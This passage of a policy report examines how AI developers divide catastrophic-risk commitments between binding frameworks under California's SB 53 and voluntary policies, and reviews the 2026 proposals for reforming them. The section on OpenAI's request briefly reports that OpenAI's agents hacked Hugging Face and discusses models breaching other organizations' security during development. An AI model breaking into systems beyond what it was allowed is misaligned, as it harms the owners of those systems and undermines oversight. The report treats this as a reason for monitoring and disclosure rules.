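Legislators could require a developer to put all its commitments on catastrophic risk in its legal framework. This would end any doubt about which promises are binding. But the developer could respond by deleting its most ambitious promises. If Anthropic had to merge the RSP into the FCF, for example, it might drop the Roadmap rather than risk a dispute over a missed goal. A single document can also be as vague as two. Developers can choose to use a single document without being required to, as Google DeepMind apparently has.

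A developer could publish a table of differences that lists each important commitment, the document it appears in and any equivalent in the other. One row of OpenAI's table could show that the PF requires safeguards during development at the Critical level and that the FGF has no matching rule. The table would take little work and would help outsiders see that a promise had moved, but it would not make any promise stronger. The company would write the table itself, though SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements would give it a reason to be accurate.

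**Minimum legal content.** The law could require every framework to contain certain commitments, such as measurable thresholds for each kind of catastrophic risk and a rule for what happens when a model crosses one. Of the four remedies, only this one directly stops a developer from promising too little. Anthropic supported part of the idea in September 2025, when it wrote that the law should require developers to provide "greater detail" about their tests and mitigations, which is a weaker requirement than making them run particular tests.

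The main objection to minimum content is that technical rules can become outdated. In December 2025, Anthropic called for a federal law with a flexible, lightweight "minimum set of standards" and warned against locking in technical approaches that might stop making sense. Minimum content also faces a political obstacle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed to gain traction, while more modest bills resembling existing industry practice had become law.

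**A duty to justify moving a commitment.** SB 53 already requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework. But if OpenAI moved its deployment rule from the FGF to the PF, it could say it was simplifying the FGF and not mention that breaking the rule no longer carried a direct penalty. Under a stronger duty, OpenAI would have to identify the rule, say where it had gone and explain why it no longer belonged in the legal framework, ideally before the change took effect.

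This duty would not have covered Anthropic's commitment to pause, which was in the RSP and, as far as the public record shows, never in the FCF. The duty could also discourage developers from adding commitments to their frameworks, although having to write an explanation is only a small deterrent.

A table of differences and a duty to justify moving promises would work well together, because the table would show where each promise is and the justification would explain why it moved. Neither would help much if the legal framework contained few firm promises.

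### What the 2026 proposals would change

Neither the SB 53 amendments that OpenAI sought in August 2026 nor California's SB 813 would regulate how a company divides its promises between documents. OpenAI's amendments would have added some minimum legal requirements, and Governor Gavin Newsom's November recommendations go further.

| Remedy | OpenAI's August request | SB 813 | November recommendations |
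|---|---|---|---|
| One document for both purposes | No | No | Not in the governor's summary |
| Published table of differences | No | No | Not in the governor's summary |
| Minimum legal content | Partly, through duties on monitoring and cybersecurity | No | Yes, through state standards |
| Duty to justify moving a commitment | No | No | Not in the governor's summary |

### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

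OpenAI published its request for stronger AI safety laws in California on 21 August, about a month after it disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections "throughout the model-development lifecycle".

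These duties would apply whichever document a company used to describe its monitoring, so OpenAI could not avoid them by putting its monitoring promises only in the PF. But OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could both bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. An agent that broke into a university's computers only to use their processing power might not qualify under that definition.

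In September, Lehane described the request differently, writing that OpenAI had advocated written notice to affected parties when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organization's security without authorization and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. That wording would probably cover the university, but it is about notice after an incident, while the August post was about monitoring to detect one.

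Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the specific request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. But he called OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". The Next Web reports that OpenAI supported the bill only after Newsom had signed it. In 2024, OpenAI opposed the bill's predecessor, SB 1047, which Engadget misidentifies as SB 53.

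The legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after the request, and no amendment of this kind has become public.

### SB 813 and AI auditors

SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a system for approving auditors. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay one at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

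The law does not require any developer to hire an auditor. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, described it as a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This may encourage developers to get audits, but the law does not specify what they must promise in their frameworks.

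An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The minimum standards would have tested compliance with existing law, so even that version would not clearly have added new content to SB 53 frameworks. GovBuddy's summary still describes the commission, although the enacted text omits it.

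A companion law, AB 1405, could have more effect on voluntary policies. It requires auditors to report whether the company followed its "internal safety standards", according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. If that phrase includes voluntary policies, an auditor checking OpenAI's compliance with the FGF would also have to report whether OpenAI had followed the PF. This would apply only if OpenAI chose to have such an audit or another law required one.

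### The November recommendations

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state officials to speed up both laws and asked for advice on stronger measures, including independent verification of developers' safety frameworks. The resulting recommendations were published on 18 November. Under them, the state would "set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

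If the legislature adopted strong standards of this kind, how a company divided its documents would matter less. OpenAI would have to meet a state standard for safeguards during development even if the FGF didn't cover them. The effect would depend on how demanding the standards were, but the governor's summary doesn't specify any capability thresholds or required safeguards.

The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR's Rif Saurous had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Another recommendation was to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This would help more people report dangers but would not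 by itself protect someone who reported a minor breach of a voluntary policy.

These are still recommendations. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
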